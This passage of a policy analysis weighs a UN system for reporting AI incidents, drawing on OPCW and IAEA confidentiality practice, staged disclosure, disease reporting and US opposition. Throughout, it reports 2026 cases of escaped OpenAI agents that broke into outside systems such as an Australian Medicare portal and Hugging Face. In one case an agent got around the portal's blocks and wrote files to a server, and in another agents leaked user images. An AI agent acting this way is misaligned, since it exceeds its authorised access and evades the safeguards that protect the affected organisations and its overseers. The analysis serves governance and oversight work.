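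The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to request only the minimum information it needs. Staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it, and where possible they must store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organisation must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country. If necessary, staff must rewrite an inspection report in a "less sensitive" form before it goes to anyone besides the inspected country.

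Guidance in OPCW (2008) gives the country that supplies information the final say over its classification and delivery. This makes governments more willing to share, but it would also let them over-classify. The confidentiality policy in OPCW (2019) devotes about 15 pages to breaches, and a special commission hears disputes between a member and the organisation. In *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy director-general called the policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive. However, a member harmed by a leak cannot sue for damages, because the annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff.

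The IAEA has similar duties. Under the safeguards rules reproduced in IAEA (2026), the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and its staff may disclose them only to colleagues whom the director general has authorised.

The OPCW and the IAEA have nevertheless both failed to keep some documents confidential. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal OPCW document about a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, and investigators concluded the next year that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach news agencies within hours of going to member states. In May 2025 the agency said it had evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. An inspected country obtaining its inspectors' documents is close to the sceptics' worst case.

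Outsiders have also broken into UN networks, or tried to:

- In 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, taken from an old server.
- In November 2016 intruders entered the network of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Canadian broadcaster CBC, which revealed the breach in 2019, reported that staff had tried to conceal how badly they had handled it. In January 2025 the agency confirmed another breach, this time of about 42,000 recruitment records.
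- In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.
- In July 2019 hackers began to break into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw for which a fix already existed. The UN told neither the public nor most of the staff affected. The news organisation The New Humanitarian revealed the breach six months later.

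Russia belongs to the OPCW, so the case in The Hague supports both sides. It shows that a member may try to steal information that the rules keep from it. It also suggests that the rules were keeping something from Russia, which would have had little reason to send officers with antennas to steal information it already received.

Most of the known network breaches exposed personal data and passwords, not inspection files. That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful intruder may never be found. The information would not be safe elsewhere either. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that a second group tried in May to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information. The UN would still be another place to steal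 from, and its record gives developers good reason not to send it full logs.

### Publishing the details later

Software security partly resolves the dilemma by separating the warning from the explanation. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the product's maker in private and sets a date for publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, usually waits 45 days. Project Zero, a research team at Google, gives makers 90 days to produce a fix. If they meet that deadline, it waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, it gives the maker only seven days.

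In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that comes even closer to what a UN body would need. About a week after reporting a flaw to a product's maker, it announces the maker's name, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. OpenAI followed a roughly similar order after its agents escaped, telling JFrog, the maker of the flawed software, 51 days before it published its full technical report.

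Governments have started to adopt staged reporting as well. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must warn a national cyber team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other affected member states, but it may delay this on security grounds. When legislators were drafting the law in 2023, more than 50 security experts objected that dozens of agencies would end up holding lists of unfixed flaws, which would attract hackers and tempt intelligence services. The objection would be stronger if reports went to all 193 UN member states.

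For the imaginary incident, the UN body could circulate the eight early-warning fields on the first day. The explanation of the flaw would go only to the product's maker. Once a fix was available and users had time to install it, the body could publish the analysis and any parts of the logs that were then safe to release. It would never need to hold the material while it was dangerous, so its poor record on network security would matter much less.

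Waiting 90 days is a drawback when developers release new models about every two months, but the lessons about misconfigured tests would still be useful afterwards. A greater problem is that attackers can identify a flaw by comparing the product before and after the fix, and AI makes this quicker. The safe period between a fix and an attack is therefore probably shrinking, whatever a reporting body publishes.

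Delaying publication also helps only if somebody can repair the fault. No waiting period makes instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen safe to publish. If a model gave someone such instructions, a UN notice could state the date, the type of model and that its safeguards had failed, but the instructions would have to stay with the developer and the investigating authorities.

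## The argument that states would hide incidents or use reports against each other

The fourth sceptical argument is that governments would choose what to report about frontier AI, and what to do with other governments' reports, for political advantage. A government that withholds the details of an unfixed software flaw may be protecting everybody or avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

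States would be tempted to hide incidents because a government that reports an escaped agent also admits that a national company lost control of its product, and perhaps that the regulator was not watching. Rivals could also turn an honest report into an accusation. If China reported an escape at a Chinese laboratory, American officials could cite it as a reason to keep Chinese models out of allied countries. Chinese exporters could likewise use an American report against American models.

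Governments will report fewer incidents if they expect others to use the reports against them. But hiding incidents and misusing reports need different remedies. Better detection makes hiding an incident riskier, but it does not stop anyone from quoting a report in a hostile speech. Confidential handling limits such speeches but does not help anyone find hidden incidents.

Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between countries. Suppose one country has 10 incidents and reports 8, while another has 20 and reports 4. The more honest country would appear to have twice as many incidents as the other, when it actually had half as many.

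### When a government gains by reporting

A government that considers only its own interests will report an incident when

*p* × *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that others will discover a hidden incident and trace it to the country. *D* is the damage if they do, including the loss of trust for having hidden it. *C* is what the country loses by reporting openly, minus any help the report brings. The numbers below are invented.

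| Situation | *p* | *D* | *p* × *D* | *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection, reports attract blame | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | Hides |
| Independent detection improves | 30% | 100 | 30 | 20 | Reports |
| Detection stays weak, but reports bring little blame | 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 | Reports |
| Better detection, but the country is too powerful to punish much | 30% | 40 | 12 | 20 | Hides |
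| The same powerful country, with protection from blame | 30% | 40 | 12 | 5 | Reports |

The last two rows matter most for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which other countries have little power to punish. Protection from blame may do more than better detection to get such countries to report incidents.

A hidden incident is exposed only if someone notices it and works out who was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. If the chance of noticing is 60% and the chance of tracing the agents is 50%, *p* is only 30%. For a failure that stays inside a developer's own network, *p* may be close to zero unless an employee talks. Even a small *C* is then enough to stop a government from reporting, and a report is worth sending only if it brings more help than blame.

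### How governments have reported disease

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tests this reasoning on meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. In 1996 an international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could document an epidemic. Governments therefore had less incentive to report cases from 1988, and more from 1996.

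Reporting changed as the inequality predicts. Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rule, and about 6% more began reporting each year under the vaccine scheme. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not change in the same way. The fall in reporting after 1988 was also much smaller in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks, where a claim to have no cases would not have been credible.

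The evidence for the rise in reporting is firmer than the evidence for the fall. The estimated fall shrank and became only weakly significant when Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard reporting method, which may explain part of the rise. But that method should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

An AI reporting body could offer a similar reward, such as expert help with an investigation or early access to other countries' reports. That would probably appeal to countries whose hospitals and ministries might become victims, but less to the United States and China, which already have most of the experts.

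COVID-19 is the case sceptics cite most readily. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) found that the WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed it after seeing media reports, an online alert service carried a translated Chinese news story, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan. None of these was a notification from China's national government. The WHO requested verification on 3 January, received details of 44 cases that day, and alerted all governments on 5 January.

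Details about the virus took longer to emerge. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the virus's whole genome by 2 January, but no full sequence became public until 11 January. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. In an interim report, the panel concluded that the Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully that month, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. A critic quoted in ACEP Now's *WHO Panel Recommendations To Stop the Next Pandemic* complained of "marked delays" in China's reporting and faulted the panel for not trying to hold the government accountable.

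Outside detection forced an admission within a day or so, but did much less to bring out information that only Chinese laboratories and hospitals held. An AI incident could easily follow the same pattern. If a victim publicly reported a break-in, denying it would be pointless, but the developer would still hold the logs.

Countries that report early do suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the variant later named Omicron on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* describes how blanket travel bans at the start of the pandemic disregarded the international health rules, and cites research finding that more than 30% of governments broke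 the WHO's travel recommendations during an Ebola outbreak.

*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains that the international system that began with a cholera conference in 1851 combined a duty to report disease with limits on measures that hurt trade. Countries often broke both parts of this bargain under the version adopted in 1969, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. It argues that the WHO's access to unofficial sources has since weakened the incentive to hide outbreaks.

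Governments do sometimes report bad news. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* records that by December 2011 the WHO had posted on a secure website 24 events that the United States had reported. Half concerned influenza, and the others included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill. The United States was willing to send routine reports to a UN agency that its rivals also belonged to, although this record does not show how many events it left out.

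### Biological weapons declarations and the nuclear operators' exchange

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. All members are supposed to submit one, but those that don't face no penalty. In the early 2010s about 70 of roughly 165 members sent a declaration in a typical year. The share first passed half in about 2021, when a little over 90 of 183 members took part.

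Even these figures overstate how much the system reveals. The Soviet Union sent declarations that did not mention its enormous secret weapons programme, yet it would have appeared as a cooperative member throughout in any count of participants. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The declarations have also given governments material for accusations. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and complained that American declarations had omitted this work. The United States and Ukraine denied the allegation. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, only China voted with it; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Under an AI reporting system, governments could similarly attack rivals for leaving things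 out of their reports.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. In May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Nearly every company that runs a commercial power reactor now belongs. Members tell one another about equipment failures and near misses, and they send teams of engineers to conduct confidential reviews of one another's plants.

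The inequality helps to explain why companies take part. Confidentiality keeps *C* low, and visiting engineers raise *p*. Nuclear operators also have an unusually strong common interest, because a serious accident anywhere may turn the public against reactors everywhere. AI developers may come to share a similar interest if one company's escaped agents lead governments to restrict every developer. But they compete much more directly than nuclear plants do, and a rival's accident may also bring them customers.

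The exchange misses some incidents. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of place at the Shika nuclear plant in Japan and started an uncontrolled chain reaction that lasted about 15 minutes. The plant's operator hid the accident from regulators and other operators until 2007. Outsiders cannot estimate what share of incidents the exchange covers because the association keeps its reports private.

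The example is awkward for both sides of the dispute about the UN. Companies from rival countries have exchanged embarrassing information for more than three decades, which sceptics of international reporting might not expect. But they do it through a private association rather than through foreign ministries.

### The November 2026 vote

UN member states are already visibly divided over AI. In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance introduced by Russia. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

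The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development and supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

Most of the objections EconoTimes reports were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks took place. The United Kingdom said that the text lacked consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States had a more substantive complaint, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

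Developing countries were divided in the vote. Cuba wanted them to have a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Paraguay voted against, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions. Procedural objections can hide political ones, and some governments may have disliked the sponsor more than the text. But the EU's complaint that the draft would prejudge another negotiation was specific, and Russia could have addressed it by changing the draft.

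The committee held recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts that day, so a recorded vote on the AI draft was normal. But 57 countries voted against the AI draft, while only three voted against a text on trade and three against one on sand and dust storms. The United States opposed the sand and dust storms text because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. By contrast, the Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, after Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations.

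The vote is weak evidence about incident reporting because none of the reported objections mentioned it. But the vote suggests that the sponsor of a reporting proposal would matter, and that governments would want to know how the proposal fitted with existing UN processes. A proposal from Costa Rica would probably have a better chance than one from Russia, regardless of its content.

The draft and the Scientific Panel's remit both cover only non-military AI. If a reporting system had the same limit, a government could avoid reporting an embarrassing incident by calling the model or the test military. Outsiders would find that hard to dispute, especially because the same general-purpose models can serve both civilian and military users.

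### China's support for the UN

China has consistently backed a central UN role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said so at a meeting in New York in May 2025 (China Daily, 2025), and a Chinese speaker called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance in April 2026 (China Daily, 2026). That September, *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) said China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

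It has also set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be headquartered in Shanghai. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said he hoped it would work closely with the UN, according to Xinhua's *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026).

Critics think China supports the UN because it expects to gain influence there. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing wants to spread a view of AI governance that strengthens state control, and that it increasingly believes it can control the UN. He expects Beijing to use the Shanghai organisation to build agreement among its members before negotiations in New York. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* adds that China sees a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and improve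 its own image. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Washington also worries that Russia and China would shape any global standards.

On a more sympathetic reading, China wants something many developing countries also want. Chinese diplomats have warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations, and CSIS finds their position broadly consistent with China's statements at earlier meetings. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable for the world. In the same speech, he called for standards on model testing and risk identification that countries would mutually recognise.

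Both readings can be true, and Chinese influence has limits. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's campaign or its proposed institutions. The 29 signatures make that less true now, but they represent only 15% of UN members. Zambia and China jointly lead a group of countries on AI capacity-building, yet Zambia abstained on the Russian draft.

For incident reporting, the content of China's reports would matter more than its reasons for supporting the UN. None of these statements, as reported, commits China to disclosing an incident at a Chinese developer. China could chair meetings and help write the reporting form while sending almost nothing, much as the Soviet Union did with its biological declarations. It could also disprove the critics fairly easily by reporting one embarrassing case in useful detail.

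### Whether a technical office can be shielded

Defenders of the UN reply that diplomats need not handle the reports. A small technical office could receive them, check them and send out warnings, and no committee of governments would have the right to edit the results. The Scientific Panel is a partial precedent, since its founders tried to insulate it from governments, companies and the UN itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, so governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative support. They also chose to draw that support from several agencies rather than from the UN's digital technology office alone.

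The insulation is imperfect, since four of the Panel's 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. That may be tolerable for a group that summarises published research, but it would be a serious conflict of interest in an office that read confidential reports about those companies.

The Panel is also easier to protect because it can work without new information from governments, which a reporting office would need. Independence could stop a government from rewriting the office's warnings, but the government could still withhold the facts. Letting the office act on reports from victims and researchers, as the WHO did on 31 December 2019, would help more. Even then, the WHO needed China's agreement to visit Wuhan, and its first mission did not arrive until 20 January.

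Governments can also put pressure on a secretariat through its budget. The United States suspended its funding for the WHO in April 2020, accusing the agency of mishandling the pandemic and deferring to China. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a Geneva audience that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states". She was describing the UN as a whole, but her remark applies to any office that its members fund.

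Governments also disagree about whether experts should be in charge, as their dispute over the Panel's independence showed. A technical office would probably recruit many of its engineers from the few countries that build frontier models, and other countries might not see its staff as neutral.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, shows how much strain assigning blame puts on a secretariat. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation's own staff the power to identify those responsible. The staff later published findings against the Syrian air force despite Russia's opposition. But Syria's government refused to let the investigators into the country, so they had to work largely from evidence gathered elsewhere.

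An AI office could expect similar treatment if it publicly blamed an American or Chinese developer, and it would have few other ways to learn what happened inside the company. Leaving blame to national regulators and courts would give governments less reason to stop cooperating with the office. But the office could then do little for a country like Australia, whose health statistics database an American company's agent had entered, if it wanted a remedy.

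## United States opposition and what reporting would be left without it

The United States might not join a UN reporting system. Since 2025 its officials have opposed most UN work on AI governance, and American companies built the models behind nearly every frontier AI incident that became public in 2026. Governments that do join could still hide incidents by reporting very little. Sceptics conclude that the system would receive almost no reports.

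### From Paris to New York

The American position was milder at first. In February 2025, the United States declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that U.S. officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. That August, the United States let the resolution creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue pass by consensus.

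The United States hardened its position on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, spoke at the Security Council. The United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, a United Nations summary of the debate. It stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day.

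A month later, an American delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive" (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). In the same session, the United States opposed a resolution on military AI because it might lead to a global governance regime.

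On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian expert. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

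Eight days later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he singled out the Global Dialogue for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". In June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. He wanted to dispel the "myth" of global AI governance developing at the UN and the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

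The summer's incidents did not soften this position. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios was more measured at the Security Council the next day, warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation). In November the United States objected to the Russian draft resolution in the Second Committee.

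### The administration's reasons

Officials have given several reasons for this position, and some of them apply to incident reporting much better than others.

One objection concerns sovereignty. According to the First Committee statement, AI governance must respect sovereignty, and the American delegate who opposed the Panel in February said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This objection is serious for a body that could order a Californian company to stop a test, but weaker for a system in which Washington decides what to report. A binding duty to report would, however, remove some of that choice.

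The administration also believes that regulation slows innovation. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Smaller firms do find it harder to pay for compliance, but a short notice costs little. The White House has itself told developers to disclose incidents to federal officials immediately, so it evidently does not think that all reporting stifles innovation.

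Most of the speeches express distrust of international bureaucracy. Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", and that such control could become tyrannical. In February the United States also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

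Fear of authoritarian influence is the US objection that bears most directly on incident reports. The American delegate said in February that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A notice sent to every UN member would reach China, Russia and North Korea. If it left out dual-use detail, it would give them little to exploit, but they could still use it to embarrass an American company.

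Kratsios's warning about drift is also more reasonable than it may sound. A common definition of an incident makes it easier to compare countries, comparisons encourage governments to set targets, and governments may eventually turn those targets into duties. An American official could find some evidence for this worry in the Panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. The Panel is not supposed to prescribe policy, but the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

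### What the United States has rejected

"Global governance" can mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to a yearly meeting. The table separates four activities.

| Activity | The American position | What it suggests for incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Control, such as limits on models or power over developers | Rejected consistently | The United States would oppose any UN body that could inspect or punish a company |
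| Standards, such as shared tests and definitions | Opposed at the global level; the administration wants American standards to spread through exports | A UN definition of an incident would probably meet resistance |
| Dialogue | Mixed. Officials speak at the Security Council and at summits, but oppose the Global Dialogue | Washington may discuss incidents in forums that it trusts |
| Exchange of incident information | None of the statements, as reported, mentions it | Undecided at the UN; acceptable in at least one channel outside it, under the September agreement with China |

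The statements therefore do not rule out incident reporting. Nextgov reported in 2026 that the US government opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". A break-in to a government database by an escaped AI agent would be such a harm.

The best evidence that the United States could accept a modest UN arrangement comes from cybersecurity. In the *Explanation of vote* in which it objected to the military AI resolution, the United States also joined the consensus on a UN working group on the security of information technology. That group had already set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents. The United States joined the consensus even though it rejected passages of the group's final report, objecting to references to gender and the UN's development goals. It also did not want the group's permanent successor to add "exorbitant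 costs" to the UN budget.

AI is a harder case. In the same document, the United States welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI, but only "outside the UN". It has also interpreted control very broadly, calling even the Scientific Panel, which has no power over anyone, "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". An office that received incident reports would have more contact with developers than the Panel does, so Washington would probably object to it at least as strongly. Calling the office technical would not be enough to overcome that objection. A system that extended the existing cyber directory, without creating a new body or mentioning governance, might have a better chance.

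### Whether the system would be empty

CSIS thought that American opposition substantially reduced the near-term relevance of the Global Dialogue, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in AI. That judgement was about governance, but the effect on incident reporting can be roughly counted.

The table lists incidents made public in 2026 for which both the developer and the affected organisation have been named. The four from May and June come from *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) describes Hugging Face as a US company, although it has users worldwide. The wiki's location in Germany is inferred from press descriptions.

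| Incident | Developer | Country affected | Who else could report it, besides the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library, 25–26 May (attempt) | OpenAI, US | US | Nobody |
| Data USA, a public data site, 28 May (attempt) | OpenAI, US | US | Nobody |
| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI, US | Australia | Australia |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June (attempt) | OpenAI, US | Australia | Australia |
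| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, US | US | EU authorities, which OpenAI notified |
| Dormant German wiki, confirmed in September | OpenAI, US | Germany | Germany or EU authorities |
| RubyGems, a software repository | OpenAI, US | US | Nobody |
| State Department visa site, disclosed in October | Anthropic, US | US | Nobody |

Three of the eight incidents crossed a border, and in each of those a foreign government could have sent a report. Coverage depends on who takes part:

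| Who reports | Share of all eight | Share of the three that crossed a border |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and the affected countries | 100% | 100% |
| The affected countries only | 38% | 100% |
| The affected countries, and the EU passes on the Hugging Face case | 50% | 100% |
| The affected countries only, and American developers stop telling foreign victims | 13% | 33% |

Excluding the three failed attempts does not change the count much. The affected countries could report two of the remaining five incidents, or 40%.

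"Empty" is therefore an exaggeration. Without the United States, a UN system could still have received reports of every listed incident that affected another country, and other governments have the strongest interest in those. It would have missed most of the rest, some of which also matter abroad. For example, an agent that attacks a library in New Mexico may later attack one in another country.

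The last row shows a more serious weakness. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, seems to have learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI. If developers had told no foreign victims, and Australia had missed both of its cases, only the German case would remain, because outside researchers discovered it. Coverage without the United States depends more on whether American companies keep notifying the organisations their agents have entered than on Washington's attitude to the UN.

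All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that every government reports everything it knows. They also cover only a small, unrepresentative part of what happened. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The seven OpenAI targets in the table would be less than 7% of that number. OpenAI was also still finding new cases. On 25 September it disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026).

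Several other incidents cannot be matched to a location. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the four additional services whose accounts its agents entered in July. The table also omits the third parties in Anthropic's four test incidents and the people and organisations that agents targeted during the UK AI Security Institute's July tests. Britain could have reported the incidents in the July tests because its own institute ran them.

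If half of the incidents behind OpenAI's notices affected foreign organisations, and their governments reported half of those, reporting without the United States would cover 25% of the incidents. Both fractions are guesses, but OpenAI could replace the first with a real number by publishing the victims' countries without naming the victims.

No Chinese developer appears in the table. This probably reflects differences in disclosure more than differences in safety, since American companies, their victims and outside researchers have published a great deal about American models. A UN system without the United States could therefore lack reports from both of the countries where most frontier models are made.

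The missing reports would also distort the record. If the incidents in the table were sorted by reporting country, Australia would have two, Germany one and the United States none, although American companies built every model involved. Anyone using the system to assess trends would have to sort by developer instead, and would still not know how many incidents stayed inside the United States.

### Australia's disclosure

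Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion at a press conference in New York on 23 September, during the UN's busiest week of the year. Defenders of UN-level reporting can cite this as proof that a victim's government can disclose an incident without American permission, but the announcement was not a report to a UN body.

Albanese's account in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) contains much of what an incident notice would need. OpenAI's research team had assigned an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which got around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or the agency's wider network, although investigators were still checking.

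The notice took a long time to reach him:

- On 18 June the agent entered the portal.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia.
- On 15 September Services Australia told the national cyber security centre.
- At the end of that week it told its minister, and Albanese heard over the weekend.
- On 23 September he told the public.

The intrusion was announced after 97 days, 84 of which passed before OpenAI sent its email. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, reports that OpenAI said it notified Australian officials after discovering the activity and had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI may therefore not have known about the intrusion for some of the 84 days. Australia used the other 13 days to establish the facts and pass them up to the prime minister.

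A report from Australia would have been useless as an early warning about the June intrusion. It would have been of limited use for shared learning because Australian investigators can examine the portal's server, but OpenAI holds the agent's logs and the records of how it trained and monitored the model. Australia was better placed to pursue accountability. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set up a taskforce led by his own department, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. None of this needed the UN, though a smaller country might not have been able to reach Altman directly.

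Reports from victims can also look political. A journalist asked Albanese whether he had timed the announcement to help his case for AI rules, which the United States and China were resisting. He said the timing was about ascertaining the facts. The 13-day sequence makes that plausible, but an American official who already distrusted the UN would have reason to ask the same question about a formal report.

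The episode suggests one modest job for the UN that needs no American consent. OpenAI sent its warning to a general mailbox, and Services Australia took five days to report it to the cyber centre. A published list of one staffed contact point per country, for developers anywhere to use, could have saved most of those five days, though it would not have helped with the 84 days.

### Europe's leverage over American companies

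The EU's reporting rules already cover American developers that sell there, even when an incident does not harm the EU. American companies have complied in at least two cases, the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki. If the EU passed such reports on, a UN body would learn of some incidents that affected only Americans.

Sceptics can fairly reply that nothing obliges the Commission to tell the UN what it learns, so the UN would receive that information only if European officials chose to send it. They might hesitate to annoy the United States for the sake of a body it rejects. Companies' reporting duty may also not cover models they never sell. This gap could matter a great deal, because the agent in the Medicare portal ran on an internal model.

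The EU would have some political support. In September 2026 more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, named Germany and Canada among them. These governments would probably join a reporting system, but few of them have a frontier developer to report on, so they would mainly report incidents as victims or, in the EU's case, as regulators.

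American companies could also volunteer information. Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for better incident reporting one day after the US president dismissed international oversight. The Panel wrote its brief on an American company's agents seven months after the United States voted against the Panel's appointment. OpenAI and Hugging Face had published enough information for the Panel to write it.

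But companies have reasons to be careful about reporting to the UN. Roytburg reports that after Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Trump singled him out by name and pointed to the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company with that experience may be happy to publish a blog post but much less willing to send a formal report to a UN office that its government opposes.

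### A later administration

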